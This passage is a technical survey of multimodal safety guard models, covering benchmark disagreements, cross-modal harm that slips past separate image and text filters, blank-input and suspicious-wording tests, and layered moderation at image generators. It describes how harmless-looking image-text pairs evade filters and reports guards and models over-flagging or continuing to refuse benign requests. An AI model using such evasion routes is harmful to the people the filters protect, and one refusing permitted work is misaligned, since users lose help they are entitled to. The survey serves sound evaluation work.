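The average recall of 0.42 on video is inflated by two of the thirteen models, which flagged at least 98% of the unsafe clips but also tend to flag harmless material. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B marked only 7% of a set of ordinary questions about images as safe, and MultiGuard flagged 68% of harmless videos paired with wording typical of jailbreaks. Without these two models, the average recall is 0.31. The highest recall among the other eleven was 0.65, from MiMo-V2.5, a general omni-modal model.

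Adding text to the video raises average recall to 0.76, and adding both text and audio raises it to 0.93, probably because the guards detect harm much more from the words than from the visuals.

Good results on one set of videos don't carry over to another, either. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B scored an F1 of 0.97 on SafeWatch, a video safety dataset, but it caught only 8% of the unsafe clips among the video-only items, which came from a different dataset.

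### The same guard on different benchmarks

The same instability affects guards for images. Wang and colleagues compared SafeAtlas Guard with earlier guards on eleven tests outside their own dataset. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guard | VLGuard (image with request) | BeaverTails-V (response) | LlavaGuard's test (image alone) | HarmBench (text request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 35.6 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 96.2 |
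| Llama Guard 4 | 63.9 | 51.8 | 18.3 | 97.0 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 36.7 | 48.4 | 75.6 | 77.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 88.2 | 74.0 | 43.0 | 97.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 89.8 | 52.5 | 67.1 | 98.3 |
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 94.1 | 79.1 | 71.7 | 100.0 |

Llama Guard 4 scores 27 points higher than LlavaGuard on VLGuard but 57 points lower on LlavaGuard's own test, so which model looks better depends on the benchmark.

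*Shieldstral* reports yet another ranking. On three image benchmarks (VLGuard, UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard's test), Mistral's guard, Shieldstral, averages 83.8, and the next best, OmniGuard, averages 77.6. Shieldstral leads on the first two. On the third, LlavaGuard leads with 81.4, about six points more than Wang and colleagues measured for it on the same benchmark. Part of that difference may be because Mistral's team could not obtain some of the test images, so the score covers only the rest.

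At least four things could make a guard's score move like this, and most comparisons change several of them at once.

#### Different definitions

The clearest evidence that definitions affect scores comes from Google's own tests. *ShieldGemma 2* reports results for LlavaGuard on the same labelled images with two prompts. LlavaGuard had an F1 of 80.0 with Google's one-sentence rule on sexual content but 63.0 with its original policy, because precision dropped from 67.2% to 47.6%. With the original policy, it was applying a broader rule than the one used to label the images.

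Scores also depend on how the images are labelled. UnsafeBench's definition of sexual content includes nudity and anything meant to arouse, while Google's covers explicit sexual acts and erotic nudity. When Google's team relabelled part of UnsafeBench under their own policies, the number of unsafe images fell sharply. On the relabelled sexual images, ShieldGemma 2 scored 64.2 and LlavaGuard, given the same policy, scored 42.1. Panchal and colleagues tested both models on the 1,054 images in UnsafeBench's sexual category, and LlavaGuard scored higher, with 84.6 against 76.7 for ShieldGemma 2. The two tests may have used different versions of LlavaGuard, but the difference in definitions probably explains much of the reversal.

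#### Different judgement targets

Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on conversations about images. Given images alone, it scored 0.0 on LlavaGuard's test, catching none of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard 4 also does much better with text, scoring 97.0 on text-only requests but 18.3 on images. The low image score rules it out as a filter for uploaded photographs, but doesn't make it a bad guard for a chatbot.

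A model's score can depend on whether it classifies requests or responses, even within the same dataset. On BeaverTails-V, GuardReasoner-VL-7B scored 87.5 on users' requests and 52.5 on the responses to them. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 87.4 and 64.8, so size doesn't explain the drop.

#### Different thresholds

Wang and colleagues tuned SafeAtlas Guard's threshold for each benchmark, but most of the rival guards return only a label and so have no threshold to tune. Some of SafeAtlas Guard's four-point lead on the multimodal tests may come from this tuning. Mistral's team used a threshold of 0.5 throughout for Shieldstral, which is a stricter test and closer to what an operator gets when first deploying a guard.

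A model can detect every harmful image and still have a low F1 score if its threshold is badly placed. On Google's internal image set for violence, LlavaGuard caught every violent image, but its F1 was only 57.0, even with Google's policy in the prompt, because its precision was 39.8%. A stricter cut-off on its underlying confidence might have removed some of the false positives.

The area under the precision-recall curve is the usual measure for comparing models without choosing a threshold, because it summarizes performance at every threshold. *ShieldGemma 2* seems to have no such comparison, although it reports an average area of 89.1% and leads of 6.8, 12.9 and 14.8 points over three other models. All four numbers match what you get by taking plain averages of the paper's F1 scores, which are each measured at a single threshold.

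#### Overlap with the training data

LlavaGuard does best on the test set that its developers made. Test images are normally kept out of training, but the training images usually come from the same sources and are labeled by the same annotators under the same policy. A guard can therefore learn patterns specific to a dataset without seeing its test images.

Piao and colleagues report that supervised training raised QwenGuard-7B's score by 27 points on LlavaGuard's test but only 1.9 points on UnsafeBench. The version of SafeGuard-VL that learned from the same data by reinforcement learning gained less on LlavaGuard's test but 20.7 points on UnsafeBench. The data therefore can't fully explain the results, and how closely the training makes a model imitate its examples also matters.

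Qu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. They trained a small classifier on image vectors from CLIP, an image-text matching model, using 80% of UnsafeBench. On the remaining 20%, the classifier scored 0.859 and GPT-4V scored 0.717. On five outside datasets, GPT-4V did better, averaging 0.830 against the classifier's 0.752, so choosing a model from the UnsafeBench results alone would have been a mistake for most other uses.

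### Generated images

Most older classifiers learned from photographs, and their scores dropped on generated images. Qu and colleagues measured F1 on sexual content in each half of UnsafeBench:

| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
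| MultiHeaded, trained on generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |

The last row suggests that familiarity is what counts, since the one classifier trained on generated images did better on them.

The researchers noticed artistic styles and grids of four or nine small images among the generated pictures that the classifiers got wrong. To test both features, they repainted real unsafe photographs in an oil-painting style, at increasing strength, and cut the same photographs into grids. They removed versions whose content had changed, which left 17 originals with 153 variations. The classifiers generally caught fewer images as the style got stronger or the grid got finer. The sample is small, but the design is good because it compares each picture with altered versions of itself.

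Some of these failures are disputable, however. The researchers kept the label "unsafe" for a painted version of an unsafe photograph, but acknowledge that it is an open question whether artistic content remains unsafe. Under a policy that exempts art, some of the misses would be correct.

There is less evidence from 2025 and 2026 than one would expect on how guards' scores differ between real and generated images. Piao and colleagues and *Shieldstral* each report a single UnsafeBench score for both kinds combined. ShieldGemma 2 was trained on both, with around 10,000 generated images per policy and 120,000 photographs from the web. It scored 88.6 on Google's internal test set for sexual content, which is entirely generated, and 64.2 on the relabelled UnsafeBench images, which are mixed. But the two sets differ in too many other ways to conclude that generated images are easier for it. Most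 of the Lexica images in UnsafeBench came from Stable Diffusion, which became popular in 2022, so even a high score on them wouldn't show that a guard can handle the output of current generators.

### Other languages

*Shieldstral* includes text benchmarks in 17 and 28 languages, but all three of its image benchmarks are in English. Its average of 83.8 therefore doesn't measure how well the model handles a photograph uploaded with a question in Arabic.

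The best evidence on images and languages together comes from tests of the models that guards protect, rather than the guards themselves. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages, including English, Chinese, Finnish and Norwegian. In about half of the pairs, most of the harm is in the image, as when a harmless-sounding question accompanies a dangerous picture, and in the rest it is in the text. The study measured how often vision-language models gave unsafe answers to these pairs.

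The models failed more often in languages with less training data when the harm was in the text, but more often in languages with plenty of training data when it was in the image. Shi and colleagues don't settle why, but one possibility is that a model has to understand a request well before it can answer it dangerously. Within the Qwen family, larger and newer models were safer overall, but safety improved more in languages with plenty of training data, and the gap between languages grew for harmful text.

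Guard models may not follow the same pattern, although many of them start from the same kinds of model. The benchmark also contains no harmless pairs, so it can't be used to test whether a guard would flag innocent questions more often in Finnish than in English. The team used GPT-5 and a Qwen guard to judge the answers, and if those judges are less accurate in some languages, that could explain part of the measured gap.

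### From a test set to a service

A recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% would be excellent on any of the benchmarks above. On a balanced test with 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe items, a hypothetical guard with these rates would catch 900 of the unsafe items and wrongly flag 20 of the safe ones. Its precision would be 900/920, or 98%, and its F1 would be about 0.94.

Now the same guard checks a million requests, of which 0.5% are unsafe:

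| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Safe | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |

Precision is 4,500/24,400, or 18%, and F1 is 0.31. More than four out of five flags are mistakes, although the guard hasn't changed. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.45%. For 90% to be correct, the rate would have to be 0.05%, or one safe request in 2,000.

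Ordinary benchmarks are too small to confirm a false-alarm rate below 0.05%. That would take about 6,000 safe items without a single false alarm, at 95% confidence. A guard that made no false alarms on 1,000 safe items could still have a true rate as high as 0.3%. The three image benchmarks in *Shieldstral* have 720, 1,000 and 2,037 items, counting both safe and unsafe ones.

Multiplying a benchmark's false positive rate by a million requests can greatly overestimate the number of wrongful flags, because the safe items in a benchmark are often borderline, while most of what people send to a real service is clear-cut. Panchal and colleagues ran their guards on 11,685 pictures from PASS, a dataset that excludes images of people, and each guard correctly passed about 99%. On UnsafeBench's sexual category, by contrast, ShieldGemma 2's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly nine in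 ten of the safe images. But pictures without people are an unusually easy test for a detector of sexual content, and even a 1% error rate would mean nearly 10,000 wrongful flags in the example above.

A higher F1 shows only that one guard agreed with a particular set of labels more closely than another did, at the thresholds used and with that mix of items. Operators can reasonably use F1 to shortlist guards if the benchmark's definitions and judgement target resemble those of their own service. They can't use it to compare harm categories unless the categories contain similar proportions of unsafe items, or to predict how many users a guard will wrongly block. For that prediction, an operator needs a random sample of its own traffic, labelled under its own policy, with recall and the false positive rate reported separately for each language and type of input. If 0.5% of requests are unsafe,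 a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about 50 unsafe ones, so measuring recall with any precision requires a much larger sample or a deliberate search for harmful requests.

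## Whether the verdict rests on the right evidence

F1 counts a verdict as correct even if the guard flagged the item because of an irrelevant word. Such a guard will misclassify harmless requests that contain the word and harmful requests that lack it. The problem is worst with cross-modal harm, where the evidence is in the combination of picture and text.

### Why separate verdicts miss cross-modal harm

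The simplest way to moderate a picture with text is to classify each separately and flag the pair if either is unsafe. Even with perfect classifiers, this rule misses cross-modal harm, where the picture and the text are each safe alone but harmful together.

Making one of the classifiers stricter replaces missed threats with false positives. The image classifier can catch the kitchen knife captioned "Waiting for her to get home" only by flagging every kitchen knife, including one captioned for Sunday lunch. The text classifier can catch it only by flagging that caption under every picture, including one of a dog at the front door.

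Adding up two risk scores would solve this example, because the knife and the caption could each supply half of the risk. But no sum works when the text can reverse what the picture means. Suppose someone looking after a thirsty toddler sends one of two pictures with one of two remarks:

| | "He's getting a full cup of this" | "He isn't getting any of this" |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle of bleach | Harmful | Harmless |
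| Jug of water | Harmless | Harmful |

Let b and w be the guard's scores for the bleach and the water, and let y and n be its scores for the "full cup" and "isn't getting any" remarks. The guard flags a pair if its two scores add up to more than a threshold t. Catching both harmful pairs requires b + y > t and w + n > t, so b + w + y + n > 2t. Passing both harmless pairs requires b + n ≤ t and w + y ≤ t, so b + w + y + n ≤ 2t. These can't both hold, so the guard gets at least one of the four pairs wrong, whatever scores it uses.

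A vision-language guard receives both inputs together, so it can in principle learn all four answers, but what it learns depends on its training. Shieldstral's training labels for pairs follow the "unsafe if either is unsafe" rule.

### Harmless halves and hidden pictures

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark in which every case pairs a safe image with safe text that becomes unsafe in combination. In its main example, a user sends a view of the ground from a rooftop and asks the model to encourage exploring new worlds. The team wrote 167 cases by hand. Good cases were hard to produce even with help from GPT-4o, which wrote 1,019 questions for 2,000 sampled images. Of these questions, 964 passed a safety check on the text alone, but human reviewers kept only 102 for the benchmark.

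The safety filters in Microsoft's Azure and Google's Gemini services rated about 95% and 96% of the entries as safe. The team cites these figures as evidence that the inputs are harmless, as intended. But a service that relied on those filters would let nearly all of the harmful pairs through. The models did not make up for this, since even GPT-4V, the best of the 15 tested, gave a safe answer in only about 53% of the hand-written cases, and 13 models scored below 50%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

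A model can give a wrong answer on SIUO even when it combines the inputs. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* lists knowledge and reasoning as separate requirements. For example, a model might connect a hand gesture in a photograph with the country named in the text but not know that the gesture is an insult there.

*VLSBench* (2024) addresses a different weakness in earlier image-text benchmarks, whose text often repeated the harm shown in the picture. The team trained three open models on text alone to refuse harmful requests, and the models then did well on several multimodal safety benchmarks, including MM-SafetyBench. A high score on those benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a model used the picture. VLSBench pairs harmful pictures with harmless-looking text, so a model has to use the picture to detect the harm.

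Guards' scores on VLSBench vary widely. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.12 for Llama Guard 4, 0.88 for GPT-5.1 and 0.97 for SingGuard-8B. Every item in VLSBench is unsafe, so these scores correspond to recall of about 6%, 79% and 94%. LLaVAShield scores highest, at 0.99, but without harmless items VLSBench can't measure how often a guard raises false alarms. On the SingGuard team's own tests, LLaVAShield caught more than 99% of the unsafe items, both for pictures with text and for pictures alone. Of the items it flagged, 91% were unsafe in the test of pictures with text, but only 34% were in the test of pictures alone.

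VLSBench also doesn't require a guard to combine its inputs. A guard that ignored the text and flagged harmful pictures would do well on it but miss nearly every SIUO pair. In *CSR-Bench*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to separate these abilities by building items that need both inputs and adding text-only controls. They warn that shortcuts based on one input can drive a model's safety behaviour.

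### Judging the parts and the whole

VLSU has separate labels for the image, the text and the pair, so Palaskar and colleagues could have a model classify all three and see where it went wrong. Accuracy was about 90% when the image, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but between 20% and 55% when a safe image and a safe text formed an unsafe pair. Models also tended to misclassify safe and borderline pairs when one part was unsafe, such as an educational question paired with a disturbing historical photograph. The "unsafe if either is unsafe" rule would produce both errors.

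In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both the image and the text correctly when it saw them separately. Palaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that models can't reason about combinations. But the models they compared classified 65% to 72% of images and 60% to 81% of texts correctly, so if errors on pairs were unrelated to errors on the parts, both parts would be right in roughly 39% to 58% of the errors, depending on the model. The actual share is lower, which means that errors on pairs are more common when the model has also misjudged the image or the text. Better perception should therefore prevent some of them, but misjudging a part can't explain the third in which both parts were right.

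Palaskar and colleagues also conclude that models rely too much on the text, because verdicts on image-text pairs generally agree more with verdicts on the text alone than with verdicts on the image alone. Among the wrong verdicts, however, agreement was higher with the image verdict than with the text verdict (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was about 0.38 and 0.15 respectively). Relying too much on the text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

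Telling a model to describe the image, summarize the text and then assess the two together helped the weaker models most. It raised F1 from 45.8 to 54.4 for GPT-4o and from 42.3 to 51.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Gemini 2.5 fell from 65.3 to 64.3. A better prompt can add little for the stronger models if they already take these steps without instructions.

### Omni-UBench

VLSU tests general models, while Omni-UBench also covers dedicated guards and directly tests whether their verdicts are based on evidence. Its 183,977 samples come from 37 existing sources and include text, images, audio, video and combinations of them. About 22% are harmless. The main comparison covers seven general omni-modal models and eight guards.

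The team converted the sources' labels to ten harm categories where it could, and four language models voted on the rest. If a multimedia item had no written statement of its harmful intent, the models judged a caption or transcript instead, so a detail missing from that text could not affect the label.

Each model receives three scores from 0 to 100. Safety measures how well it detects harmful content, and utility is the share of ordinary questions that it passes. Reliability is 100 × (1 − false positive rate), averaged over two special tests, one with blanked-out inputs and one with suspicious wording. The balanced score is the geometric mean,

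(safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3),

which punishes a very low score on any of the three. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scores 80.3 on safety, 34.5 on utility and 12.2 on reliability. A plain average would give it 42.3, but its balanced score is 32.3.

Average recall was 0.39 on SIUO and 0.63 on VLSBench. The two versions of GuardReasoner-Omni inflate the VLSBench average, which is 0.57 without them. They caught 99% and 100% of the items, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* lists VLSBench among its training data. Recall also falls on deliberately disguised requests.

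### Verdicts on blank inputs

The masking test in Omni-UBench takes samples from seven datasets and replaces the harmful input with an empty input of the same type: a blank image of the same size, silence of the same length, a blank video clip, or a repeated filler word for text. Because the harmful content is gone, an "unsafe" verdict has no evidence behind it.

Averaged over the four kinds of input, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 87% of the masked samples and MultiGuard flagged 77%. OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 flagged almost none. MultiGuard classifies content from a model's internal vectors. Omni-UBench tested its own reconstruction of MultiGuard, so the original may behave differently.

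Passing the masking test is weaker evidence than failing it. A program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score, because the test detects only baseless "unsafe" verdicts. OmniGuard-3B, for example, flagged none of the masked samples but caught only 5% of the SIUO pairs.

### Harmless requests with suspicious wording

For the over-sensitivity test, the team took stock instructions from datasets of harmful requests, such as a request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown, and paired them at random with harmless pictures, recordings and videos from ordinary question-answering benchmarks. One of the utility tests uses the same pictures, so comparing the two tests shows the effect of changing only the wording.

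| Model | SIUO pairs caught | Ordinary picture questions flagged | Same pictures flagged with suspicious wording | Masked image samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 93% | 79% | 99% |
| MultiGuard | 51% | 0% | 84% | 79% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% | 0% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% | 0% |

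MultiGuard passed nearly every picture when asked its original question but flagged 84% of the same pictures when the question was reworded, so its verdicts depended largely on the wording of the instruction.

GuardReasoner-Omni-7B had the highest SIUO recall of the 15 models, but the table shows that it flagged harmless pictures with suspicious wording just as often as it flagged SIUO pairs. OmniGuard-7B flagged very little of either. Changing the threshold would not help a guard that can't tell the two groups apart. Only Gemini and MiMo flagged the harmful pairs much more often than the harmless ones. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different material, and with 150 SIUO pairs each recall figure could be off by up to 8 points.

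### Changing only the decisive detail

Masking removes the entire input, while a more demanding test removes only the detail that makes the request harmful and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) runs this test with 1,181 image-text scenarios and 2,452 edited versions. It tests how vision-language models answer users, not how guards classify requests.

Each scenario comes with a correct decision (answer, answer with caution, warn or refuse) and notes on the evidence for it. Li and Liu had 11 models answer the request normally, report the relevant evidence when prompted separately, and answer the edited versions. GPT-5.4 compared the results with the notes. In a check of 200 records, it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of the decisions and 84.3% of the evidence ratings.

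Across all the records, 29.8% had a correct decision but incomplete evidence, and only 9.8% had a correct decision with adequate evidence. Models scored about 71 out of 100 both on finding the relevant words and on finding the relevant visual details, but only 43.6 on explaining how the text and picture were related. The low score matches the weakness on image-text pairs in VLSU. However, an incomplete report doesn't prove that the model ignored the evidence when it answered, because the report came from a different prompt.

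The edited versions avoid that problem because they test behaviour. For the edits that made a harmful request harmless, a model succeeded if it warned or refused before the edit and helped afterwards. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 58.4% of cases and the worst in 30.4%. The models failed in different ways. Claude recognized 77.9% of the harmful originals, but in a quarter of those cases it kept warning or refusing after the harm was gone. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision recognized only 37.0% of the originals but almost always stopped warning or refusing after the edit.

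Li and Liu also found that Doubao chose the right level of caution more often when the prompt asked for a decision and its evidence (51.1% of cases) than in its ordinary answers (31.0%). Doubao could often identify a danger that its answers did not reflect, which favours a separate classification step. But when asked for an explicit decision, Qwen3-VL-8B did 8.3 points worse and LLaVA-OneVision 12.4 points worse.

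### What fine-tuning changed

Omni-UBench also fine-tunes five general models as guards on 9,426 labelled examples, and concludes that this kind of training improves safety but reduces reliability. The table shows each model's safety and reliability scores before and after fine-tuning, with each score averaged over its two parts.

| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.5 → 87.2 | 94.0 → 95.0 | 88.6 → 76.2 |
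| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 47.6 → 79.8 | 99.3 → 98.5 | 95.3 → 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 74.0 → 87.4 | 94.8 → 96.8 | 72.4 → 55.7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 36.3 → 80.5 | 53.0 → 95.7 | 51.1 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 80.3 → 87.1 | 34.5 → 96.8 | 12.2 → 61.5 |

The conclusion holds for the three models that were reliable before training. MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged no silent recordings before training and 96% of them afterwards. But the two least reliable models improved on all three scores. Reliability ranged from 12 to 95 before training and from 56 to 76 after, so training seems to have moved every model towards a similar level.

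The training data may explain why that level is so low. The harmful examples include items from MM-SafetyBench and a collection of harmful audio requests, and the over-sensitivity test took stock instructions from both sources. The harmless examples are ordinary questions, so a model trained on this mixture can get the right answer by treating the instruction itself as the sign of harm. After training, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged 88% of the harmless pictures paired with suspicious wording, up from 45%.

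If this explanation is right, developers could avoid the loss of reliability by adding harmless examples with the same instructions, much like Shieldstral's contrastive pairs. *Omni-UBench* doesn't test this, so it doesn't establish that safety and reliability have to trade off.

### Whether the framing is at fault

The classification format alone doesn't produce these baseless verdicts, even though a one-word label doesn't require a reason. The two models with the highest balanced scores on Omni-UBench, MiMo-V2.5 (91.9) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (87.6), had no guard training. Both answered in the same safe/unsafe format as the dedicated guards, yet flagged none of the masked inputs.

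The contrast between OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni also suggests that the faults belong to particular models. Both are built from Qwen2.5-Omni and explain their verdicts, but one misses most subtle harm and the other over-reacts to wording. Reliability also rose with size in the Qwen-Omni series before any guard training, from 12.2 with 3 billion parameters to 72.4 with 7 billion and 88.6 with 30 billion, though the largest model also belongs to a newer generation. But a service can't always use the larger model. Running MiMo-V2.5, which has 311 billion parameters, on every message would cost far more than running a guard with 7 billion.

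Targeted training may help smaller guards. *SingGuard* reports results on difficult requests, including some whose harm appears only when the picture and text are combined. SingGuard-8B caught 91.7% of the unsafe requests with a precision of 89.3%, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of the same size, caught 26.9%. The SingGuard team made the combined cases for training and testing in similar ways, so the lead may shrink on someone else's data. The gains are also uneven across model sizes, since the 2-billion-parameter version caught 92.1% and the 4-billion-parameter version only 67.3%.

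Palaskar and colleagues argue instead that the problem is a fundamental limitation rather than a weakness of particular models, because accuracy fell in every model they tested as the verdict depended more on the image and text together. The Omni-UBench results give them some support. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 29% of the SIUO pairs and flagged 37% of the harmless pictures with suspicious wording. But that model dates from 2025, and a decline shared by the models of one period doesn't show that later models will share it.

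Framing moderation as classification makes these failures easy to overlook. If every training example with a certain phrase is unsafe, training rewards a guard equally for recognizing the phrase and for understanding the request, and a test set built the same way gives both the same score. The difference appears only when the data also contain harmless examples with that phrase, such as the same caption under a different picture.

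## Blocking and reviewing content by classifier in deployed systems

Companies that run image generators can check a request at several stages, with different information available at each. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague in a raincoat and asks an image editor to put her in a bikini. The photograph is harmless and the request doesn't mention nudity, but the result would be a sexualized picture of a real person who may never have agreed to it. A customer of a swimwear shop might send nearly the same request with a photograph of herself.

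### The path of an editing request

The service can start by comparing the upload with known illegal images through perceptual hash matching, which reduces a picture to a digital fingerprint and searches for that fingerprint in a database. OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind* explains that this works even after someone has resized or compressed the file. In a 2025 letter to a US senator, OpenAI says it applies such a filter to image uploads across all its products, with exemptions for some customers. Hash matching can't detect new images, though, and it ignores what the user wants done with the picture.

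OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a language model that first checks each request against the company's policy and refuses those that violate it. Refusing at this point avoids the computation needed to generate an image, but the text alone may not show whether a request is harmful. For example, "put her in a bikini" is harmless if "her" refers to a cartoon animal. A separate safety reasoning model therefore examines all the text and images that go into the generator, and OpenAI analyses prompts and uploads together to detect malicious edits.

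The generator's input can differ from what the user typed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that draws on live web searches while turning a basic prompt into an image. A check on the generator's final input can cover material that a search adds after a check on the user's message.

The generator may also decline the request or draw something milder than the user asked for, such as the colleague in a summer dress. The protection then comes from the generator's own training, not from a separate classifier.

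Finally, the safety reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the only check that covers what the generator drew, including nudity that nobody requested. To tell whether the woman in the picture is a real colleague or an invented person, the model needs the upload as well.

The last check is harder for animated images. OpenAI added animated GIFs to its image generator in November 2026, and Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), a news report on the release, summarizes the system card. A GIF can be harmful because of its movement or the order of its frames, even when every frame is acceptable. OpenAI applies some stricter rules to GIFs than to still images, but acknowledges that violations of this kind are still hard for it to detect.

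Runway, which makes a video generator, also combines several methods. Its *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes hash matching on all user uploads, a classifier for abuse images that are not in any database, and further classifiers that detect attempts to create such material.

A smaller service may have only one check. In a worked example from NVIDIA's *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data*, a vision-language model labels each picture and question as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. It passes a street scene paired with a question about traffic signs, and blocks a picture of a man stealing a car stereo paired with a question about how to break into a car like that. The software can also check answers, but the example doesn't do this, so a harmful answer to an innocent question would reach the user.

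Adding checks reduces missed harm but increases false alarms. Suppose a service runs three checks, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss 0.1% of harmful requests, but they would block about 3% of harmless ones. In practice the mistakes are probably related. OpenAI uses the same safety reasoning model on the generator's input and output, so the model may miss the same kind of harm in both an upload and the finished picture.

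None of these checks can establish whether the colleague agreed to the edit, so the service has to write a rule about what a classifier can detect. A rule such as "no swimwear edits of uploaded photographs" also blocks the swimwear shop's customer.

### What a flag leads to

OpenAI's guide for developers lists several responses to flagged content besides blocking it: sending it to a human reviewer, taking action against the account, and adding obstacles, such as limits on the number of requests, for people who repeatedly misuse a service. The choice depends partly on how much detail the classifier returns. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier that gives an overall verdict, a verdict and score for each harm category, and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered each category. A developer could use the category results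 to block one category and send another to reviewers.

The categories don't all cover the same inputs. The category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, so a developer who relied on this classifier alone would have no specific check for images of child sexual abuse.

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a graduated response in ChatGPT for attempts to find or create sexual material involving children. The service removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours, and shows a warning that explains the harm and directs the user to specialist support. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the authorities. A user flagged by mistake therefore loses a day's access at first, and the most severe penalties require more evidence than a single flag.

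Some misuse is easier to detect across many requests than in a single request. For biological risks, OpenAI combines the signals from its image checks with automated and human review of conversations, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of misuse.

### Published error rates for image generators

The Images 2.5 system card reports how often harmful pictures got past all the checks. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce images that break its policy and sorted the outcomes into three groups: the generator drew a safe picture, the system blocked the request or picture, or the user would have seen an unsafe picture. The table shows results for Sunburst, the more accurate of the two versions overall. The last column, calculated from the two before it, leaves out the safe pictures and gives the share of the remaining outcomes that the checks let through.

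| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Shown ÷ (blocked + shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
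| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 4.7% |

The overall figure of 1.09% makes the checks look better than they are, because more than three quarters of the prompts led to a harmless picture that needed no blocking. Of the rest, about one in 21 got through, and for wrongdoing it was more than one in five. Even these shares may be too low, because OpenAI counts any blocked prompt as a success, including prompts from which the generator might have drawn something harmless.

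How much the checks contribute to safety also varies widely by category. Almost all the protection against sexual images came from blocking, whereas most prompts meant to produce hateful images led to safe pictures. The generator's training may explain this, or the prompts for hate may have been less effective.

Some of these percentages are based on only a few unsafe images. The figures for wrongdoing are consistent with 7 unsafe pictures from 245 prompts. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% in Images 2.0 to zero, which is consistent with a change from one unsafe picture in 39 to none. Overall, Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 1.64% of prompts and Flare, the other new version, for 1.41%. None of the differences from Images 2.0 in this measure was statistically significant.

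For Images 2.6, released in November, Arab 48 reports rates of 1.72% for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare on 3,077 adversarial prompts. These are higher than September's rates, but OpenAI found no statistically significant overall difference between the new versions and their predecessors.

The September card doesn't report how often the system wrongly blocks content. Its main test can't measure this because every prompt in it is meant to produce a forbidden image. For the check on biological risks, OpenAI says precision and recall are comparable to those of its text systems but doesn't give the numbers.

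Even a low rate of wrongful blocking would affect many people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its products. A service of that size that wrongly blocked one request in 10,000 would block about 400,000 legitimate requests a week. The rate of unsafe images in the test can't be scaled up in the same way, because ordinary users rarely send prompts like the test's.

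OpenAI also reports that it now evaluates its checks less by whether they match a taxonomy and more by the harm that reaches users. This is closer to what Hu and colleagues recommended for text chat, but the results are harder for outsiders to reproduce because they depend on OpenAI's judgement of which outcomes are harmful.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model card for the Nano Banana 2 generator, describes safety work in more general terms. It mentions a range of evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) with internal safety teams, in line with Google's policies.

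### Ranking suspected abuse images for review

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Vetted organizations can use it for free. The classifier examines what a picture shows instead of searching for a known fingerprint, so it can detect new images, including AI-generated ones. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that it returns risk scores that help reviewers decide which pictures to examine first.

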